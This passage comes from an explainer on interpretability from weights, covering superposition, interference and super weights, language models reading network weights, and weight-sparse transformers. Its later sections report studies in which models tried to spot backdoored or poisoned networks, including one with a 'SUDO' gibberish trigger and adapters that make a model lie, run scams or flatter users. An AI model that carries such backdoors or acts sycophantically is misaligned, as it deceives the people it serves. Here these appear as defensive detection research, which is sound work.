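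Even the direct route is not exactly linear, because of normalisation. Suppose a component adds 2 to the stream along some direction. If normalisation divides the stream by 4, the next layer receives 0.5. If other components have made the stream five times as large, normalisation divides it by 20 and the next layer receives 0.1. Attention also makes the effect of weights depend on context. The same value and output weights have a large effect when a token receives 90% of a head's attention, and almost none when it receives 1%.

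As with the boundary detectors in InceptionV1, one can measure a connection's effect across many inputs. If the effect changes sign from one input to another, no single weight can describe it.

Language also has fewer regularities that let a reader infer some weights from others. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, much as a convolution does across an image. But while rotating one curve detector's weights gives those of another, knowing how a model connects "Barack" to "Obama" doesn't help predict which surname follows a different first name. Months and numbers have regular structure, and their embeddings reflect it, but a large part of what a language model must store is arbitrary facts, and no general formula could predict the weights that store them.

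### Superposition in vision models

Vision models differ from language models here only in degree, because InceptionV1 has superposition too. Its layer mixed4c contains the car neuron built from windows above and wheels below, but the next layer has no dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues found that the weights instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty in telling them apart can't explain the mixing. Later layers can still distinguish them as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

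Superposition also appears in layers much earlier than the car detector's. Gorton studied a neuron in InceptionV1's second layer that earlier researchers had been unable to classify. Her sparse autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. In the layer mixed3b, she split a neuron that seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

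Gorton also found that features extend over more neurons than researchers had assumed. InceptionV1 divides mixed3b into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the known curve detectors are in the 5 by 5 branch. When she trained an autoencoder on all the branches together, no feature was confined to that branch. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights there, and curve detectors were among the most concentrated. An analysis limited to one branch therefore misses part of these features.

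But the number of features in superposition depends on how one counts them. Fel and colleagues tested a standard sparse autoencoder on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles and spheres. It split each shape into several features, and the best match for a shape explained only about 53% of its variation. Versions that allowed a feature to occupy several dimensions explained 93 to 97%. If InceptionV1 represents curves as one continuous loop, counting each segment as a separate feature would likewise overstate the amount of superposition.

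There is also evidence that language models are less tangled than the toy models suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a relatively small share of MLP neurons is enough to trace how a model produces a particular behaviour. It suggests that newer MLP designs may let models represent more features while keeping few neurons active, and recommends making full use of neurons before replacing them with learned features. But a sparse circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes polysemanticity as a pervasive problem in current models. Reasonably complete circuits also contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

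## What happens when a language model's weights are read directly

Writing out all of a language model's virtual weights and measuring what each one does can show how serious these obstacles are. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with a transformer small enough to make it feasible. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with one block of four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every direct path between two components is a fixed product of matrices.

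Tokens, positions and outputs have known meanings, but the MLP neurons do not. The researchers therefore replaced the MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs while keeping only a few features active at a time. A correction term adds back the transcoder's error, so the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original.

The rewritten model has six families of virtual weights. In the table, an "input" is one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions in the text.

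| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current input → output score | 21.0 |
| Current input → feature | 21.0 |
| Feature → output score | 16.8 |
| Earlier input → output score, through each head | 83.9 |
| Earlier input → feature, through each head | 83.9 |
| Pair of inputs → attention between them, in each head | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. All of them are products of a much smaller set of stored numbers, so training can't set them independently.

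### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the score of some token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to that token. They took the average over about 537 million tokens of training text. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model considers a token almost impossible, because a moderate change to that token's score then barely affects the probabilities.

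Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, the same measure by which Olah and colleagues separated real weights from interference. For a weight to an output score, removal changes the loss on each prediction by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if the token is the right answer.

Two invented weights from the same token show how a weight's size can be misleading. The first has a value of 2 and points to a token that the model gives a probability of 0.1% and that never comes next. Each time the source token occurs, this weight has an effectiveness of 0.002, and removing it lowers the loss by 0.0009. The second has a value of 1 and points to a token that the model gives a probability of 30% and that comes next 30% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.105, about 50 times that of the larger weight, and removing it raises the loss by 0.09 on average.

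### The largest weight from "IN"

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output scores is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

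Both endpoints of this weight are tokens, so a mislabelled feature can't explain the odd connection. It is an interference weight in a trained transformer, of the kind Olah and colleagues studied in toy networks. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top continuations were in capitals.

None of the three paths predicts the right ending on its own. The direct path, which also includes the position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

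Other large weights are correct. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, while its most negative weights connect it to pieces of European words, such as " fran". Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes this list. By contrast, the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French and other European words connect it to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

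A feature that fires on newlines, mostly in blocks of code, is harder to read because its large positive weights alone don't show how it works. The largest come from positions, but the position signals that arrive directly and those that arrive through attention almost cancel, so position has little net effect. The weight from the newline token is weakly positive and ranks far lower. The feature gets most of its excitation through attention, from earlier tokens that are typical of code. It gets similar excitation on spaces and tabs, but strong negative weights from those tokens keep it from firing strongly on them.

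### How many weights matter

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on text held back from training to see how much of the model they could discard. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token, and guessing uniformly would give 8.32.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results at every stage. Removing 99% of the weights left about as many as the original model has parameters, and the model's predictions were much poorer.

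They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them, close to the half that random noise around zero would produce. But the positive values added up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones, and tens of per cent of the weights were helpful by a statistically significant margin. Extrapolated to the whole model, that leaves tens of millions of helpful weights to interpret.

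A less strict standard gives a smaller number. An estimated 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.4% is about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates ignore how removing many weights at once would change the value of the rest.

Turner and colleagues conclude that better ways of ranking weights won't produce a short description of this model, and that finding a better basis is more promising. For example, if the model treats many tokens alike because they all end words, one weight from "end of a word" could replace thousands of weights from individual tokens. They have not found such a basis. Their transcoder also contains several polysemantic features, so some of the complexity may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

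### Token connections in larger models

Nobody has measured the helpfulness of every virtual weight in a large model, but a cheaper check can remove some of the noise. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used one to describe transcoder features in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their method has three steps:

1. Multiply the vector that activates the feature by the embedding of every token. This gives one connection per token. Keep those that are extreme compared with the rest, with a threshold of 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other two models.
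2. Find the features in earlier layers that connect most strongly to this one, and add the tokens that describe them to the list.
3. Run the model on each token in the list, and keep only those that actually activate the feature.

The third step is necessary because the threshold can't exclude all noise. If the connections from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were random numbers from a bell curve, about three would still pass the threshold. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that many strong connections matched those they could trace when running the model on relevant text, while others were not consistent across contexts. The method also lists the output tokens that a feature promotes, but it has no equivalent check for these, so they are an optional part of the description.

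For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the descriptions were as good as or better than those from existing methods, which collect text that activates a feature and ask another language model to explain it. For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that weights alone can mislead, and they used a second method based on activations.

### Attention heads in CLIP

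The hidden directions in a language model have no names. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, partly gets around this because it represents images and text in the same space. Researchers can embed a phrase such as "mint green" and compare it with a direction inside the part of CLIP that processes images. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to read attention heads without running the model on any images.

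For each head, they multiplied the value and output matrices together, because the two stored matrices can change without changing their product. They then applied the singular value decomposition, which writes the product as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each u is a direction the head reads from the residual stream, the matching v is the direction it writes, and σ is the strength of the connection. The analysis covered the last four of the model's 24 layers. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 terms per head, for a total of 4,096 pairs of directions.

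The method described each direction by approximating it as a sum of a few phrases with positive coefficients. It added one phrase at a time, choosing the one that best combined a match to the unexplained part of the direction with similarity to the phrases already chosen. For the strongest direction of one head, the list began with "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15) and "scarlet reds" (0.15). For another head, it began with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

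These lists look more convincing than they should, because every matrix has such a decomposition and the procedure favours phrases that go together. Editing the model provides better evidence. Gentile and colleagues used the descriptions to choose which individual directions to strengthen or weaken. Without retraining, these edits made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and unsafe content, and better at classifying images. The edits would probably not have had the intended effects if the descriptions had been arbitrary.

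However, this reading is incomplete because how much a head writes along a direction depends on what it reads and where it attends. The product of the value and output matrices does not determine where the head attends. Layers near the end of the network are also the easiest to compare with text, because little further processing separates them from the shared space.

### One weight that can ruin a model

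Most individual weights in a large language model matter very little, but a few are exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, stops it from writing coherent text. They call such a weight a super weight. The table shows how removing this weight affects average accuracy across seven tasks and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text.

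| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove it, but restore the activation it produces | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP layer and connects hidden neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. The neuron has an unusually large activation, and multiplying it by the weight produces an enormous value in that coordinate. Residual connections carry this value through the rest of the network at the same size, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight reduces the value by 75%.

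Nobody could have recognized the weight's importance from its size, since some of the 7,000 others were larger. Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt through the model and looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of each MLP's last matrix. An input spike identifies the neuron and an output spike identifies the coordinate, which together give the weight's position. They then removed the weight to test its effect. In most models they found no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six.

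Removing the super weight also changed the model's predictions. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight made "the" roughly twice as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. The super weight therefore suppresses common function words and punctuation, though this describes the effect of removing it more than how it works. Restoring the enormous activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

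### What later work found about super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, for instance, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and removing those had no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not every model depends on super weights. But size was already a poor guide in Llama-7B, so the test may have missed the important weights in the other five models.

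The same nine weights in OLMo-1B were among those producing the largest spikes on every one of 1,000 passages. Super weights therefore do not depend on the prompt used to find them.

Other research partly explains the enormous activations. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that this neuron becomes extremely active only on the first token of a text, and that its outgoing weights send most of the activation to a few coordinates, including 2533. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such activations to a single channel that aligns with certain rows and columns of the MLP matrices.

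According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation then turns a token with such an activation into an almost constant vector with few large entries. This allows the token to become an attention sink, which receives a lot of attention despite containing little relevant information. The super weight's endpoints therefore have identifiable roles in how the network distributes attention, but neither represents a property of the text such as "past tense" or "French".

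However, the model doesn't need that exact number. *Superweight Surgery* deleted the super weight from OLMo-1B and trained a small patch to one row of the matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by spreading the weight's function over other connections, without restoring the original weight.

### Giving weights to a language model

Large language models can take in far more numbers than a person can, so researchers have begun to test whether they can read weights. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra named the game for each of four game-playing networks without using any tools. It also named the shapes drawn by three image generators with 23,824 weights each. With language models of 270 million parameters,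 it failed in all four attempts to identify from the weights alone which model was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree with users. With a tool for inspecting attention, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the game test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both did no better than chance, so the correct answers must have come from the arrangement of the weights.

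However, most of the information was in the first layer. The networks take a 10 by 10 grid as input, and the prompt states which inputs represent the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles, so every first-layer weight has one known endpoint. If an object never appears in some cell, the weights from that cell keep their small starting values, like the weights from always-black pixels in the digit classifier. In a simple heatmap of weight sizes, a person can see the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

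To test for deeper reading, Goworek and colleagues trained networks of about 17,000 weights on three new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to one of nine holes and hits the mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout well but missed that the obstacles are shots fired by the ship, and called the game Frogger. In a shooting game, Astra worked out in one of three attempts that "up" and "down" fire shots, because both actions had strong weights although the player never moved up or down.

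A Breakout network was much easier to read when an AI model, Astra, had set its weights directly instead of training it. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, whereas nearly all the weights are non-zero in a network trained in the usual way. Astra and Claude each translated the network into a Python program. They could analyse its weights with code but could not run the network on any input. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. This suggests that the number of weights is less of an obstacle than how training arranges them.

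### Arithmetic and guesswork

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names. Claude's local calculations were often right. For example, one network had stopped training after three steps. Batch normalisation stores a running variance that starts at 1 and, by default, keeps 90% of its old value at each step. After three steps, the starting value contributes 0.9³, or 0.729. Claude found stored values near this number and inferred that the network had trained for about three steps.

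Claude was much less reliable about what the networks recognised. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude found this division in the signs of the last layer's weights and named all ten classes correctly in one test. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude found the new grouping but assigned names in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It also described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

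Most of these tests ran only once, and Claude had no calculator, so they don't establish what a model could do with more time or tools. They do show that when a dataset is famous, naming it correctly is weak evidence that the model read the weights. Claude's answers combined measurements from the outer layers with guesses about familiar datasets, and it reported tracing only part of the middle layers.

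Following the whole computation is difficult even in much smaller networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse on those with 3,457. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to simulate transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to compute a whole MLP block at once, it got 45% right, which it could have achieved by ignoring the MLP's weights. It reached 99% on new transformers only when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the remaining steps.

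Kabra and colleagues also trained a reader to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. All the abnormalities in its training data were harmless. On one common type of backdoor, the reader scored a compromised network as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time, but at the setting that caught 94% of compromised networks, it also flagged 20% of clean ones. The reader was less accurate when the backdoor bypassed the attention weights.

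### Looking for a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues tried a similar task on real, though small, language models. They trained models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that the word "SUDO" in angle brackets made them write gibberish. Astra and the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to pick the poisoned one without running any code. The researchers also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time.

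| What the reader had to find | Astra | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |

Qwen's totals in the first two rows leave out attempts that ran out of turns. When the malicious adapter instead had a backdoor triggered by a keyword, neither reader did measurably better than chance.

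Astra's perfect score came from the embedding table. A few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text still had their random starting rows in the clean model, but training had changed them in the poisoned one. The same kind of evidence exposes glitch tokens. Astra concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they had probably appeared in the random gibberish that the poisoned model learned to write. In the model poisoned at the end, which differed from the clean one by small changes throughout its weights, Astra usually pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early. It did not find the real trigger in any of these attempts.

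## Training models whose weights can be read

The Breakout network that Astra wrote was easier to read than a trained one, largely because most of its weights were zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

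### Forcing weights to zero

Each training step starts with an ordinary AdamW update of every weight. The procedure then keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a tiny matrix has six entries and may keep two:

| | Six entries |
|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90, 0, −0.03, 0, 0, 0 |
| After the update | 0.91, 0.01, −0.01, −0.04, 0, 0.01 |
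| After the cut | 0.91, 0, 0, −0.04, 0, 0 |

The fourth entry has replaced the third. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if a single step makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero and gradually lowers the number allowed, usually over the first half of the run.

Sparsity helps with two of the obstacles described earlier. First, it makes the choice of axes matter, even in the residual stream. Four of the eight weights in our two-input network were zero before we rotated it by 53 degrees, and none were zero afterward, so a limit of four non-zero weights would rule out the rotated version. Second, sparsity discourages superposition, because a neuron that can read from only a few residual channels can't easily use a feature spread over hundreds of them.

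Gao and colleagues also modified the standard design to keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer. They gave the model a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens, and the model adds these scores to its output. The table is easy to read because each entry links two tokens, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which.

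### Isolating a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to follow at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote.

Each neuron, attention channel, and read from or write to a residual channel is a node, and each non-zero weight is an edge between two nodes. A pruning program gives every node a switch that, when off, freezes the node's activation at its average over the training data. The program adjusts the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. A switch has no gradient because it is either on or off, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct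 answer.

At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a normally trained (dense) model that predicted code equally well. As a check, Gao and colleagues also did the reverse and switched off only the circuit, which severely damaged performance on the task.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two stages:

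1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the embedding of the token that opens the string. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, the quote-type neuron, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key, which determines where it attends, and the quote type as its value, which is what it copies. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The output weights turn a positive value into a double quote and a negative value into a single one.

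The numbers in this example are invented, but their signs match the real circuit. Suppose the text has 20 tokens, and the query times the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. The opening quote then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89%, of the attention. If it is a double quote, its type is +1 and the head outputs 0.89. Output weights of 2 and −2 turn this into scores of 1.77 for a double quote and −1.77 for a single one. The double quote then has a probability of 97%. If the string opens with a single quote, the type is −1 and both scores change sign.

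Each of the nine weights can therefore be read as a statement about quotes. But the two neurons and the attention head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this account leaves out 32 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

Gao and colleagues tested their reading of the bracket-counting circuit on the whole model. This circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the model counts this way, it should sometimes close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 20 average 0.1, the same as one among 10. The unpruned model did make this mistake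 on long nested lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for full blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion.

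For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that the method guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights, but at a "terrible cost" in training. The guarantee covers the weights that are zero. For harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models.

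To learn about dense models, researchers have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the channel that encodes quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. These results are preliminary and concern the dense model's activations, so they don't make its weights any easier to read.

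### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. The circuits looked readable but often worked differently from the full models.

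Drori invented a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Nothing in the stories would teach a model to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the original models:

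| What Drori compared | Original model | Pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when choosing "he" or "she" | Mostly on the name | Equal on every token |
| A node in the first layer | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
| A node in the second layer | Does not tell questions from statements | Detects questions |
| Choosing the pronoun for the first of two names of the same gender | 81% correct | Almost always wrong in many runs |

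The last row comes from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by finding the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs produced circuits that used the second rule. The full model can't have relied on that rule, because it usually gave the right pronoun when both names had the same gender.

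Pruning can produce such circuits because it can remove nodes that offset the ones it keeps. Suppose four nodes contribute 3, −1, −1 and −1 to a token's score. Their total effect is zero, but if pruning removes the three negative ones, the remaining node seems to be a strong detector. Normalisation makes this easier because a pruned model has a smaller residual stream, so normalisation magnifies the few contributions that are left. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the original model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

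The objection is to the pruning method, and Drori says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Drori also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. In hindsight, Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. In the comments, a researcher who had run similar experiments called the evidence about changed nodes and attention patterns very crisp, but had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros.

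Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other inputs. They still have an answer to part of the objection. Switching off their circuits seriously damaged the model's abilities, which could not happen with the circuit for the nonsense task because the model never had that ability. The bracket prediction is stronger support because it came true in the unpruned model. Neither result shows that every edge in the other circuits plays the role assigned to it.

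*Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied 16 predictions in a model trained on children's stories and found that a circuit of 20 neurons was usually enough to reproduce each one. For some predictions, however, removing the circuit left much of the correct token's probability intact, which indicates that the model had other routes to the same answer.

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, suggested a stricter version of pruning. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary can restore any of the others to make the result as bad as possible. In the example with four nodes, restoring the three negative ones would expose the false detector. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

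### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is not to prune at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single weight, leave the rest of the model intact, and try to describe when the weight matters. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero. At every position, measure how far the prediction moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
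2. Collect the most affected positions, which together account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Give these contexts to a language model, which proposes a rule for when the weight matters, written as a short Python function. Repeat to get 100 candidates.
4. For each rule, run the model with the weight restored only where the rule holds, and again with the weight restored only where it doesn't.
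5. Score the rule from the losses in these runs, and keep the best one.
6. Score that rule again on text that the language model never saw.

Let L be the loss of the intact model, L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L₊ the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds, and L₋ the loss with it restored everywhere else. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₊ − L)/(L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₋ − L)/(L₀ − L)

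score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that the rule captures, and inverse is the share that the rest of the text captures. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a rule that is always true would get a perfect score. A rule that picks half the positions at random would score only about 0.5.

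### The "import or from" weight

One weight in the sparse code model connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203 in an MLP layer. The language model's rule was that the current token is "import" or "from", two words that Python programs use to load other code. In Python, the rule is a single line:

`return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']`

Removing the weight changes the average loss by 0.00042. The model's loss on this kind of text is about 2.34, so take L = 2.34000 and L₀ = 2.34042. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. To the nearest per cent, this means:

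| Where the weight is active | Loss | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.34000 | 100% |
| Nowhere | 2.34042 | 0% |
| Only on "import" and "from" | 2.34000 | 100% (recovery) |
| Everywhere except "import" and "from" | 2.34042 | 0% (inverse) |

The score is the smaller of 1 and 1 − 0, which is 1. If the rule had mentioned only "import", and "import" accounted for 60% of the effect, recovery would be 0.6 and inverse 0.4. The score would then be 0.6, and the rule would fail.

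The average change of 0.00042 is small because most tokens in a program are neither of the two words. If those words made up 1% of the text, removing the weight would change the loss at their positions by 0.042 on average.

The rule shows when this weight matters, but not which next tokens it makes more or less likely, what neuron 1203 represents, or why the model needs the connection. A weight can therefore pass the test without being directly readable.

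### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled non-zero MLP weights from four models: the sparse code model, a sparse model and its matched dense one from Drori's work on stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. They report three pass rates:

| Model | Same text | One new text sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
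| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows how each rule scored on the text the language model used to write it, and the second shows how it scored on one separate sample. The robust rate uses ten further samples and counts a weight only if its average score reached 0.75 and was reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. This rate is the best of the three for comparing models, because it excludes weights that passed by chance on one sample.

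Other figures from the same work use different measures. Its abstract gives 12 to 31% of weights without naming a measure, and this range matches none of the columns. Its introduction gives 20 to 30% for the sparse models and 0 to 3% for the dense ones, but only for weights whose removal greatly affects the loss.

The difference between sparse and dense models appeared with all four language models used to write the rules, although the choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points. Part of the difference may arise because few individual weights in the dense models have a large effect. When removing a weight barely changes the loss, noise can decide whether its rule passes. The low pass rates for dense models therefore show that this test can't describe their weights reliably, but they don't rule out that descriptions exist.

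All these rates also exclude weights that are exactly zero. About 99% of the weights in the sparse code model are zero, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can correctly say that most of its parameters have an explanation, but for nearly all of those parameters the explanation is that a zero weight has no effect. About 85% of the nonzero weights fail the robust test.

Some of those weights may fail only because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while a string is still open. Rules limited to the current token scored −0.98 at best, because the same character can open or close a string. A rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Rules of this kind also can't express ideas like "this name refers to a person", so a weight that depends on meaning would fail even if a person could describe it easily.

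Where the test works, it can add detail that a neuron's name leaves out. For example, one neuron in the code model seems to detect numbers. The rules separate its nine non-zero input weights into weights for numbers with one, two or three digits and some more general ones.

### Layers without an activation function

Sparse training leaves the nonlinearity in place, so a weight's effect can still depend on whether a neuron is active. Bilinear layers remove this obstacle. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study them in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

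(w · x)(v · x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The result is a sum over pairs of inputs, and the coefficient of each pair is the same in every context. This would help with InceptionV1's boundary detector, whose expanded weights cancelled to zero. If R and L are again the amounts of texture on the right and left, a bilinear neuron with w = v = (1, −1) does a similar job:
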